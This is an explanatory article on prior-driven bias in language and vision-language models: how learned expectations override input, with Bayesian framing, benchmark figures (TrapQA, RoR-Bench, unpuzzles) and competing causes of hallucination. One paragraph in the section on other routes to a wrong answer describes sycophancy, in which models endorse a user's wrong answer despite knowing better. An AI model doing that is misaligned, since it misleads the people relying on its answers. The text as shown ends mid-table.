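# Prior-Driven Bias as a Cause of Hallucination in AI Models

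## What does it mean for a model's prior to override its input?

Prior-driven bias is the tendency of an AI model to treat a new input as the usual case even when the input shows something unusual. For example, a model shown a realistic picture of a five-legged dog and asked how many legs it has will most likely answer four. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) put that question to five leading models of the time. The models got 2.5% of the counts right on mammals with an extra leg and made no mistakes on unaltered pictures. The answer "four" comes from training, where nearly every dog has four legs, and not from anything in the question.

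The wrong answer is a hallucination, a fluent output that is false or unsupported by the input. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source material, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and a model's summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. The four-legged answer is also intrinsic. This division sorts errors by how the output relates to the source, whereas prior-driven bias is one of several competing explanations for how the output came about.

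### From tokens to answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model may receive the name DEEPSEEK, for instance, as D, EEP, SEE and K. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over an enormous body of text gives the model detailed expectations about what usually appears together. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, usually also has an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that the language model can process alongside the text.

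The network is a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent every token. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token's position to another's, for example from the image patch showing a leg to the position where the model will write its answer.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, calculated this for "heads" and "tails", then rescaled the two probabilities to sum to one. The same method works for "four" and "five". If "four" gets 0.9 and "five" gets 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1, and the log-odds is the logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects add on the log scale.

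### Prior and evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new information, splits the log-odds of an answer into two parts. For the dog it reads:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{five}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{four}\mid\text{image})}=\log\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{five})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{four})}+\log\frac{P(\text{five})}{P(\text{four})}$$

The last term is the prior, which is what the model expects before it takes the picture into account. The term before it is the evidence, which is how much more probable this picture would be if the dog had five legs than if it had four. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, apply the same rule to models that receive a picture and a text passage pointing to different answers. They measure the prior by asking the question without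 either one. A model's answer with the input withheld is called its input-removed baseline. In the dog example, only the picture identifies the animal as a dog, so the question has to include the word "dog" when the picture is withheld.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior favours four legs by 99 to 1 and the picture favours five by 1,000 to 1. In base-10 logarithms, that is about 2 for four legs and 3 for five. The difference of about 1 in favour of five means odds of roughly 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. The picture outweighs the prior here, as it should, because its evidence is stronger.

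If the model gives the picture half its proper weight in log-odds, the picture contributes 1.5 instead of 3. The prior still contributes 2, so the model now favors four legs, with a probability of about 76%. The answer flips even though the picture is just as clear and the expectation is no stronger. Barua and colleagues capture this with a multiplier on each source of evidence, which is 1 when an observer weighs the evidence correctly and 0.5 for the picture here. Doubling the weight of the prior would also flip the answer, so the bias has to be defined as giving the prior more weight relative to the evidence than the task warrants.

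If the picture is poorer, with the dog half in shadow, and the evidence favours five legs by only 20 to 1, correct weighting still gives four legs a probability of about 83%. The model's answer is then wrong, but its reasoning is sound. So a single prior override, a case in which the model gives the answer its prior supports although the input supports another, does not prove bias. The same problem has come up in research on conflicts between text and pictures. Barua and colleagues recount that earlier work described vision-language models as having a "blind faith in text". They attribute much of that behaviour to text that carried stronger evidence than the pictures, and they show that a model can side with the text while giving visual evidence more weight.

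Researchers cannot calculate exactly how strongly an input supports an answer, so they use conflict items, which are test cases where the prior and the input support different answers and the input has little ambiguity. For pictures, these are usually counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing with one change, such as a three-stripe logo with a fourth stripe. Vo and colleagues had people review all their generated images and discard the poor or debatable ones. The default answer is the one that would be right for the unaltered thing, and the bias rate is the share of all responses that match the default answer on items where it is wrong. When the pictures are this clear, a high bias rate is hard to explain as a sensible response to weak evidence.

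How much a model should rely on its prior depends on the task. A question about what a document claims should be answered from the document, but if someone asks whether the claim is true, what the model learned elsewhere should also count, perhaps decisively. *Task Matters* (2025) found that pushing models to rely more on the provided text can help on some tasks and hurt on others, where stored knowledge should dominate. For images, *Seeing is Believing* (2026) cites a similar split, in which expectations learned from language help with high-level reasoning but often mislead when the task is to report what is visible. Counting a dog's legs is a task of the second kind. Because most dogs have four legs, a model that relies on its prior will be right about nearly every picture, which makes the habit easy to miss.

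### A prior from the wrong setting

A model can weigh the evidence correctly and still fail because its prior doesn't fit the cases it is given. For dogs in general, prior odds of 99 to 1 in favor of four legs are, if anything, too cautious. But people seldom ask how many legs a dog has unless something looks odd, and in a test set where half the dogs have an extra leg, the prior odds should be even. With even odds, the same shadowy picture that favored five legs by 20 to 1 makes five legs about 95% probable. A model that still answers four has carried over expectations that suited its training data. This error looks the same as underweighting the evidence if we see only the model's answers. However, a model that underweights evidence needs to make more use of the picture, while one with a misplaced prior needs to account better for where its pictures come from.

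*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch between training and use, usually called distribution shift, among the sources of error in language models. The paper's example is the question "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?"

Coin flips make it easier to separate a poor prior from faulty updating, because the correct answer can be calculated. With no flips in the prompt, every model that Gupta and colleagues tested favoured heads. When the prompt included a run of flips, the models' estimates moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that older flips had somewhat less influence. Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the remaining error to the poor prior and little of it to faulty updating. One of their results fits that explanation less well. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, models without instruction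 training still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80% whatever the stated figure was, so they almost entirely ignored that evidence.

Later tests cast more doubt on the idea that models update well. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found inaccurate updating across model families and release years, though reasoning before the answer helped. The errors were mostly numerical slips by models that had set up Bayes' rule correctly. In *BayesBench* (2026), which also used coins, predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to 50% while larger ones often became overconfident after a few flips. This overconfidence is nearly the opposite of the fault in the dog example. It seems safest to use Bayes' rule to measure over-reliance on the prior, and to leave open whether anything inside the network resembles it.

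### Other routes to a wrong answer

Many hallucinations come from missing knowledge rather than a strong prior. Kalai and colleagues asked a language model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not picked up the date in training cannot infer it. They also prove a rough lower limit on such errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model with no further training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In the dog case, the model has plenty of true knowledge about dogs but applies it to an animal it does not fit.

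Other researchers make the same distinction. *HALoGEN* (2025) traces false statements back to the training data and puts cases where the data contained the correct fact in a separate category. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) separates models that lack the answer from models that have it but give a wrong one. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick between two similar scientists using a description that ruled one of them out. Many of the wrong choices came from models that answered the relevant factual questions correctly when asked them separately.

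Failed perception, such as missing the fifth leg, is unlikely to explain most of the errors on pictures. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it recovered the leg count with 95% accuracy. *NoLan* (2026) reports a similar result for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. When the full model was wrong about whether an object was in the picture, its image encoder alone was usually correct. However, the rest of the network may not be able to use the information that a classifier can extract.

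A model may also give a false answer because the user suggested it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) links this behavior, called sycophancy, to training on human feedback, and notes that models sometimes endorse a clearly wrong answer despite having the information to reject it. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues produced a similar error by asking models to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three. Models accepted the inflated number more readily when the picture contained more objects. The wrong number in that experiment came from the prompt, whereas the question about the dog mentions no number.

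Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading makes hallucinations persist through the later stages of training. Their argument explains why an unsure model answers at all, but the prior is still needed to explain why it answers "four". The two causes can work together, since a model rewarded for guessing will tend to guess the familiar answer.

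An answer that contradicts the input doesn't prove that a prior caused the error. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and one model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The correct count can be found from the prompt alone, and training is unlikely to have given the model a firm expectation about it. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the model is poorly suited to the task, which is harder because words are split into tokens. Distinguishing between these causes takes extra tests, such as repeating the question with the input removed.

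### Names for the same thing

"Prior-driven bias" is not a standard term, and researchers have mostly used their own names for the effect. Those who work on images often call it a language prior. *HalLoc* (2025) defines a language-prior hallucination as one where the question alone makes the wrong answer more probable than the right one. The 2022 survey uses "parametric knowledge bias" to mean that a model puts stored knowledge ahead of the text it receives. The name refers to parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) uses the shorter "parametric bias" more narrowly, to mean that a model is more likely to stick to its original wrong answer if that answer also appears in the document.

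In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) coined the term "knowledge-driven hallucination" for output that contradicts explicit evidence because general knowledge has overridden it. Their test material included descriptions of business processes with the steps reversed, such as a sales order that begins with the confirmation and ends with the customer's first inquiry. Hu and colleagues prefer the term "inference misalignment" for a mismatch between the answer the prompt supports and the one that common associations favour. Their term covers both misread documents and faulty reasoning about everyday situations.

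Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, use "prior override" to describe a model that is shown a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder and reports a parrot. *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* covers models that process sound and video. The meaning of "prior" also varies slightly between papers. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) uses it for the probability of a sequence of tokens, so a model can fail to produce a correct answer merely because that answer is an unlikely string. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, uses "prior-driven completion" for a model that fills a gap because it has no evidence, which is a different failure from setting aside evidence it has.

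## Why does training make models favour the familiar answer?

Training scores a model on its average error, and the familiar answer is usually right. Each time the model predicts a token, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A confident wrong prediction raises the loss far more than a confident right one lowers it, but training minimizes the average loss over all the training data.

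Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training includes captions stating how many legs a dog has, and that 1 caption in 1,000 gives a number other than four. A model that ignores the picture and always gives "four" a probability of 99.9% has a loss of about 0.001 on the usual captions and 6.9 on the exception. Its average loss is about 0.008 per caption, so learning to count legs perfectly could reduce the loss by no more than that. If half the dogs had an extra leg, even the best model that ignored the picture would have an average loss of about 0.69, nearly ninety times as much, and training would favour counting much more strongly.

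Even a predictor with the lowest possible average loss would use the prior on ambiguous inputs, but it would answer "five" whenever a picture clearly showed five legs. Real models do worse than this, probably most of all on rare inputs, because the training data contains few examples of them and getting them right lowers the average loss only a little.

### Improbable answers

In 2023, this line of thought led to a prediction that researchers could test on text alone. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, expected models to do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even on mechanical tasks with only one correct answer. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule:

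$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The last factor, the prior, should make no difference in a mechanical task, because only one output fits the input and the first factor is zero for all the others. But a trained network rarely learns the first factor perfectly, so it leaves some probability on several outputs, and the prior then influences which one it produces. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does so internally.

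The main example in "Embers of Autoregression" is rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence from a news site, and 13% when it was a jumble of words. It also reversed lists of words more accurately when the result was a probable sentence (97%) than when it was improbable (53%).

Some errors show the prior's effect more directly. The researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one, then enciphered the result. GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own" in "a bridge of their owl", and "otters" as "others". Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the expected word more often than the one in the message. This could happen if, for example, a model's imperfect decoding of the cipher favours "owl" by 20 to 1, but the rest of the sentence favours "own" by 1,000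 to 1. The model will then write "own" with odds of 50 to 1.

Models seem to have trouble mostly with producing improbable text rather than reading it, which counts against the alternative explanation that odd sentences are harder to process. Rot-13 shifts each letter by 13 places, half the alphabet, so enciphering and deciphering are the same operation. Yet with ordinary English sentences, GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the English was the output and 21% when it was the input.

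How often a task appears in training data matters too. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly in 80% of trials, but into reverse alphabetical order in only 32%. The researchers estimated that alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in web text. Ascending and descending order for numbers are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model interprets the evidence less reliably when a task is rare, so the prior has more influence on its answer. When GPT-4 tried to decode a message in a rarely used cipher that shifts each letter by ten places, it sometimes ignored the message almost entirely and produced a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

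Not every error favours the more familiar answer. In one case GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption", which is the rarer word. The prompt's instruction to decode a cipher probably caused this error.

These models are now old, and training for step-by-step reasoning has since made the effect smaller without removing it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show...*, repeated several of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on rot-13 still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on the improbable messages before answering.

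### Familiar statements

A prior can also favour a statement because it appeared in the model's training data. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, studied this by asking models whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. If George Bush was governor of Texas, for example, then he is a politician from Texas. The researchers then replaced the premise with a random one about the same people or places, such as that Bush resided in Texas. The hypothesis is still as true as before, but the new premise doesn't imply it. A model that answers that it does is probably relying on its prior instead of the premise.

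McKenna and colleagues separately asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and treated "true" as a sign that the training data attested the statement. With random premises, GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted the inference 41% of the time when it had answered "true" and 19% of the time otherwise, a 2.2-fold difference. The ratios were 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. Those two models were trained only on next-token prediction, so later training on instructions or human feedback can't have caused their bias.

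Random premises sometimes imply the hypothesis by chance. The researchers found this in 9.6% of cases, too few to account for the whole gap unless those cases clustered heavily among the statements the models labelled true. When they told GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true, the two rates fell only to 39% and 18%, so the instruction made the model's answers a little more cautious in general but hardly less biased.

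The second bias McKenna and colleagues found concerns word frequency. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and specific statements tend to imply general ones. For example, anyone who sprints also runs. An inference is therefore more likely to hold when its premise uses a rarer word than its hypothesis. Models relied on this pattern even when the premises were random, which made it useless. Names were replaced by placeholders such as "location X" so that the models couldn't recall facts about them. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference when the premise was rarer than the hypothesis. The frequencies came from Google's counts of words in books, a rough substitute for the models' own training data.

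Either habit can make a model look more capable than it is. GPT-3.5 scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect) when its belief about the hypothesis matched the correct answer, but only 11 when it didn't.

### A theory of shortcuts

Hu and colleagues set out to turn the idea of a dominant association into a theory. One question in their test collection, TrapQA, describes a theoretical physicist who won a Nobel Prize and several other honours but "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 Instant both chose Einstein.

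The theory describes answering as a two-step process. The model first picks out a key, a feature of the prompt that suggests what it is about. The key then calls up a task, such as naming the person associated with a discovery. In the example, the words "special relativity" lead by a well-worn path to Einstein, while the words "did not formulate" should lead to ruling Einstein out. The model doesn't have to commit to one path. The probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *z* is a weighted sum over all pairs of keys *k* and tasks *t*:

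$$P(y\mid z)=\sum_{k,t}P(k,t\mid z)\,P(y\mid z;k,t)$$

The weights start from how common each pair was in training. Hu and colleagues write this as $\pi(k,t)=\pi(k)\,\pi(t\mid k)$, the frequency of the key multiplied by how often the task goes with it. Let a star mark the correct path and an *s* the shortcut. If π stands for how common a path was in training, and *q* for the probability that the path gives to its own answer, their main theorem comes to this:

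$$\frac{P(y_s\mid z)}{P(y^*\mid z)}\gtrsim\frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*}\cdot\frac{q_s}{q^*}\gtrsim 1$$

The odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly the ratio of the two paths' frequencies in training times the ratio of how strongly each path leads to its answer. If the path to Einstein was 50 times as common and both paths lead to their answers equally strongly, Einstein is about 50 times as probable as Fermi.

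The theory assumes that, once the prompt has narrowed the choice to two keys, nothing else in it changes their relative plausibility, and it assumes the same about the tasks. In the log-odds version of Bayes' rule, this sets the evidence term to zero and leaves only the prior. The words "did not" then have no effect, and the model favours the more common association. The theory was supposed to explain why a model would give so little weight to a decisive phrase, but it assumes this instead. The final bound of "at least 1" doesn't add much either, since Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the more frequent path and assume that it leads to its answer at least as firmly as the correct path does.

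They acknowledge that the assumption is meant for keys that rarely appeared together in training, so the model never learned how one bears on the other. If the keys did appear together often, the model may use the prompt properly and avoid the error. It's unclear which case the Einstein and Fermi example falls under. The two names surely appear together often in physics histories, but special relativity must appear much less often with a denial that someone formulated it. The theory is imprecise here because its formal part treats the two candidates as the keys, while its worked example treats the phrases as the keys.

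An appendix gives a more believable version, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of any path by up to some factor *B*. The shortcuts are then sure to outweigh the correct paths if together they were more than *B*² times as common in training, or more than 100 times if *B* is 10. This is Bayes' rule with a cap on how much the evidence can count. The cap then needs explaining, because a sentence that rules Einstein out should count almost without limit. One possible reason, from McCoy and colleagues' account, is that the model has only imperfectly learned how inputs relate to answers.

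### Knowing the facts and still choosing wrongly

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and paired those whose profiles were most alike. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained. Models answered without web access, once with only the two names and once with both full profiles in the prompt.

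The models also answered two separate yes-or-no questions, or probes, about the deciding fact. If the description says the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics and the candidates are Einstein and Edward Witten, the probes are "Did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten. A model that answers both correctly has all the facts it needs to answer the main question.

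| Model | Thinking | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Errors (names only) when both probes were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% |
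| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% |

Guessing would give a 50% error rate, so DeepSeek without reasoning did not do much better than chance. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because Gemini wrote the questions. Depending on the model and setting, 36% to 80% of errors were on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly, and at most 5.5% were on questions where it had answered both incorrectly.

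DeepSeek without reasoning got both probes right on 1,741 questions and still chose the wrong scientist on 600 of them. Lucky guesses on the probes can account for very few of those 600 errors. One probe always has the answer yes and the other no, so a model guessing at random would get both right about as often as both wrong, and DeepSeek got both wrong on only 51 questions.

However, a model can fail to use a known fact without following a prior. With only two options, any wrong answer names the candidate that the description rules out, whether or not the model favoured that person. The model also has to recall a fact about two people, apply a negation and eliminate one of them, and it may make a mistake at one of these steps if it answers immediately. Asking the same question without the deciding sentence would help distinguish these causes by showing which scientist the model favoured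 beforehand.

Two further results give some support to the idea of a misleading association. All eight combinations of model and setting got the same ten questions wrong, far more than independent errors would produce. Shared associations could cause this, but so could questions that are unusually hard for any model. Models also made more errors when they were missing the fact that eliminates the wrong candidate than when they were missing the fact about the right one. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rates were 46% and 32%. We'd expect this if models keep favouring the wrong candidate until something rules that person out.

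When the prompt included profiles with the relevant facts about both people, models almost always followed them, which limits what can be concluded from the result. The names-only errors therefore come from a conflict between things the model has learned, where the prompt determines which of them is relevant. This conflict is less direct than in the five-legged dog example, where the input itself shows the answer.

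### Everyday constraints

TrapQA's second set puts the deciding information in the prompt. It has 500 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, and draws its tempting answers from a large collection of human word associations. In one scenario, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to check a trailer's brakes, and the model must choose whether to tow the trailer there or walk without it. In another, payroll scans receipts while a toll agency requires the original for a refund, so payroll should get a copy. Models sometimes chose to walk without the trailer or give payroll the original. A question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash has the same structure.

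DeepSeek's non-reasoning model chose wrongly in 36.4% of the 500 scenarios, Claude in 16.2%, GPT in 8.8% and Gemini in 3.6%. At least one of the four failed on 211 scenarios. The scenarios require no obscure knowledge, so these failures come closer to a prior overriding the input. But the scenarios do depend on an unstated inference (nobody can test the brakes of a trailer that isn't there), and some of the errors may come from missing that step. Associations collected from people may also differ from the ones a model has learned.

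### More thinking and better detection

On the scientist questions, longer reasoning helped some models much more than others. Claude's error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, although the DeepSeek figures compare a chat version with a reasoning version. GPT-5.2 barely improved, and Gemini got slightly worse.

Extra thinking seems to have helped Claude mostly by getting it to use what it already knew. Its error rate fell from 19.0% to 2.6% on questions where it had both facts right, but only from 39.7% to 28.9% on the rest. A plausible reason is that writing out who won which prize puts that fact into the model's context, where it works rather like a supplied profile.

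The errors are hard to detect. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors that look for signs of uncertainty, for instance by checking whether repeated answers agree, scored between 0.53 and 0.58. Detectors that read the model's internal activity scored between 0.57 and 0.66. A checker that compared both scientists' full profiles with the description scored 0.99, but it had information that the others lacked.

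How well stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones varied by model. Without reasoning, DeepSeek gave an average confidence of 84.9 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers. Gemini on low thinking averaged 97 for right answers and 76 for wrong ones. Similar confidence in right and wrong answers would be expected if a strong association produces both.

### Is frequency really the cause?

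In all eight settings Hu and colleagues tested, models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two scientists. This is the opposite of the most obvious prediction if models favour common associations because they are common. The fame score was based on the length of each scientist's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. Claude on low thinking erred on 17.4% of questions where the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.2% of the others, while GPT-5.2 on high thinking erred on 8.2% and 13.5% respectively.

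This doesn't refute the frequency explanation outright. A model may produce a famous name more readily, but it has also learned more about famous people and can rule them out more reliably, and the second effect could hide the first. The cases where a model answered exactly one probe correctly partly avoid this problem. Its probe answers didn't settle the choice, so a preference for fame should have been easier to detect. In those cases the models chose the more famous scientist between 45% and 50% of the time, which shows no sign of such a preference.

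Hu and colleagues reply that the shortcut is specific to a relation. In their account, a strong link between a person and a particular award, institution or field misleads the model, regardless of the person's overall fame. This is plausible, and it fits the Einstein example, where the link to special relativity matters more than the name. It also saves the theory by making it depend on how often the task occurs given the key, rather than on how often the key occurs.

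The proof supports that second frequency less than the theorem suggests. Hu and colleagues drop a correction factor from it because the factor is bounded. But if each task appears almost only with its own key, the factor cancels the task frequencies, and the theorem depends on key frequency alone. When the keys are the two candidates, as in the formal part of the theory, this dependence is close to the fame effect that did not appear in the data.

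The larger problem is that nobody has measured the relevant frequencies in the training data. Hu and colleagues had no access to this data for the models they tested, and they state that they neither measured the frequencies nor identified frequency as the unique cause of any error. Until someone measures them, a relation-specific link is easy to propose after each error and hard to rule out.

Results are mixed for open questions, where the model can name anyone or anything. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40 to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer, while 20 to 40% named something that appeared more often than the correct answer alongside the subject of the question. The first figure suggests a larger role for general popularity than TrapQA does, and the second is lower than we would expect if the bias were purely relation-specific. Both are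 hard to interpret without knowing how often a random wrong answer would meet the same condition.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) instead examines how errors vary with the popularity of the subject in the question, separating errors that follow an association with the subject from those that don't. Association errors made up 1% of responses for the least popular subjects and 14% for the most popular, while other errors fell from 94% to 34%. So more training text about a subject gives a model more correct facts about it, but also more associations that can lead to errors. The larger fall in other errors may partly explain why simply comparing error rates for popular and obscure subjects gives the opposite result to the one prior-driven bias predicts.

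### Setting the frequencies by hand

To test the effect of frequency, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial data, controlling how often each pattern appeared. Two patterns shared most of their tokens but had different cues, each with its own answer. One of their illustrations is "Happy New", which leads to "Year", and "Happy Groundhog", which leads to "Day". The more common pattern had between 2 and 100 times as many examples as the rarer one. After training, the researchers gave the model the rarer cue and measured how often it produced the common answer.

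They divided this error rate by the rate at which the model answered the common pattern correctly, to get a relative error rate *R*. With *P* for the ratio of common to rare examples, the results followed a simple formula:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

Here α and *P_c* are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in the imbalance therefore adds about the same amount to the relative error rate. This pattern held up to the tested ratio of 100 to 1, but the line has to flatten eventually because the error rate can't exceed 100%. Every cue had a consistent answer in the training data, so false or contradictory examples can't explain the errors.

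The error rate also rose logarithmically with the length of the shared text relative to the cue, and with the size of the model. The effect of length may be relevant to TrapQA, where a few words such as "did not formulate" have to outweigh a paragraph of biography. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of model size to larger models compressing patterns more efficiently and losing rare distinctions in the process, but this explanation is more speculative than the measurements.

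Artificial token patterns differ greatly from scientists' biographies, so the exact formula may not carry over. But Zhang and colleagues also found that more frequent knowledge tended to displace less frequent knowledge in OLMo, an open model whose training text is public. Researchers could also use a model like OLMo to test the relation-specific explanation properly, by counting how often each scientist in a TrapQA question appears in the training text together with the relevant award or institution.

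## Why do models answer a familiar question instead of the one asked?

A prior can favour a whole solution as well as a single word. Well-known puzzles appear with their answers on many websites, so a model learns each puzzle's solution. If someone changes a detail that the solution depends on, the model may still give the original answer.

One such puzzle starts with 100 closed lockers in a row. The first person to walk past opens every locker, the second closes every second one, and the third changes every third one, opening it if closed and closing it if open. This continues until 100 people have passed. Each locker changes once for every number that divides its position, so locker 6 changes with people 1, 2, 3 and 6 and ends up closed. Only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so the 10 lockers left open are 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100.

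Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, shortened the puzzle in which 100 people take turns opening and closing 100 lockers, stopping it after the second person. The first person opens every locker and the second closes every other one, so 50 remain open. An unspecified version of Google's Gemini still answered 10, the answer to the original puzzle. Nothing in the shortened version leads to that number, so it almost certainly came from the original.

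OpenAI's o1 made a similar mistake on the Linda problem, a classic from psychology. In the original, readers see a description of a socially engaged woman named Linda and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more probable, because adding a condition can never make something more likely. In the altered version, the description already says that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the movement. The second is now certain. o1 chose the bank teller and explained the rule about added conditions. It also quoted the original options as the "classic form" of the problem but didn't mention that the new ones were different.

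### Altered puzzles

Malek and colleagues made 97 well-known puzzles trivial in this way, changing the wording as little as possible, and called the results "unpuzzles". Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) solved 94% of the originals and 63% of the unpuzzles. OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) solved 88% and 74%, and GPT-4o (August 2024) solved 75% and 20%. The researchers also read the solutions that eight of the models wrote. Each of the eight answered between 14 and 40 of the 97 unpuzzles wrongly with a solution almost identical to the one for the original puzzle.

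Some errors had other causes. Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked how many socks to take from a drawer of identical green socks to be sure of a matching pair, and it answered 11. The correct answer is 2, and the answer to the original puzzle, which had three colours, is 4.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a similar test in Chinese with 158 pairs of text questions, mostly at primary-school level. Each altered question had to require a different approach from the original, have only one reasonable answer, and change as few words as possible. In one original question, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the model has to work out when they will meet (after about 2.3 hours). In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) scored 86% on the original questions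 and 23% on the altered ones, while o1 (December 2024) scored 86% and 30%. The average drop across all models was 52 percentage points.

Like the question about the cars, 32 of the altered questions have no solution. o1 identified these as unsolvable 14% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 3%. These failures may come from a more general expectation that questions have answers, rather than from memory of a particular puzzle. But they account for only a small part of the overall drop. Without those questions, o1 would have scored about 34% and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%.

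Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*. They call it "phantom recall" when a model confidently gives a remembered solution that no longer fits. The best models they tested, released between October 2024 and May 2025, solved nearly all the originals. Three people checked the answers to the variants and found that o3 got 60% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. Small open models ranged from 22% for Mistral 7B to 50% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

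### Keeping the logic and changing the words

A low score on altered puzzles doesn't show why a model failed. The original and altered versions differ in their logic, their answers and how often the model has seen them. The model may be unable to solve the altered version.

Malek and colleagues tested this by rewording 64 of the unpuzzles. One original puzzle involves chameleons of three colours. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, and the task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. In the unpuzzle there are 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. The reworded version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who change teams in the same way. The logic is the same, but the text no longer resembles the famous puzzle. If a model does better on the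 football version, familiarity is the most likely reason it struggled with the chameleons.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these 64 puzzles, for models released between August 2024 and April 2025.

| Model | Original | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
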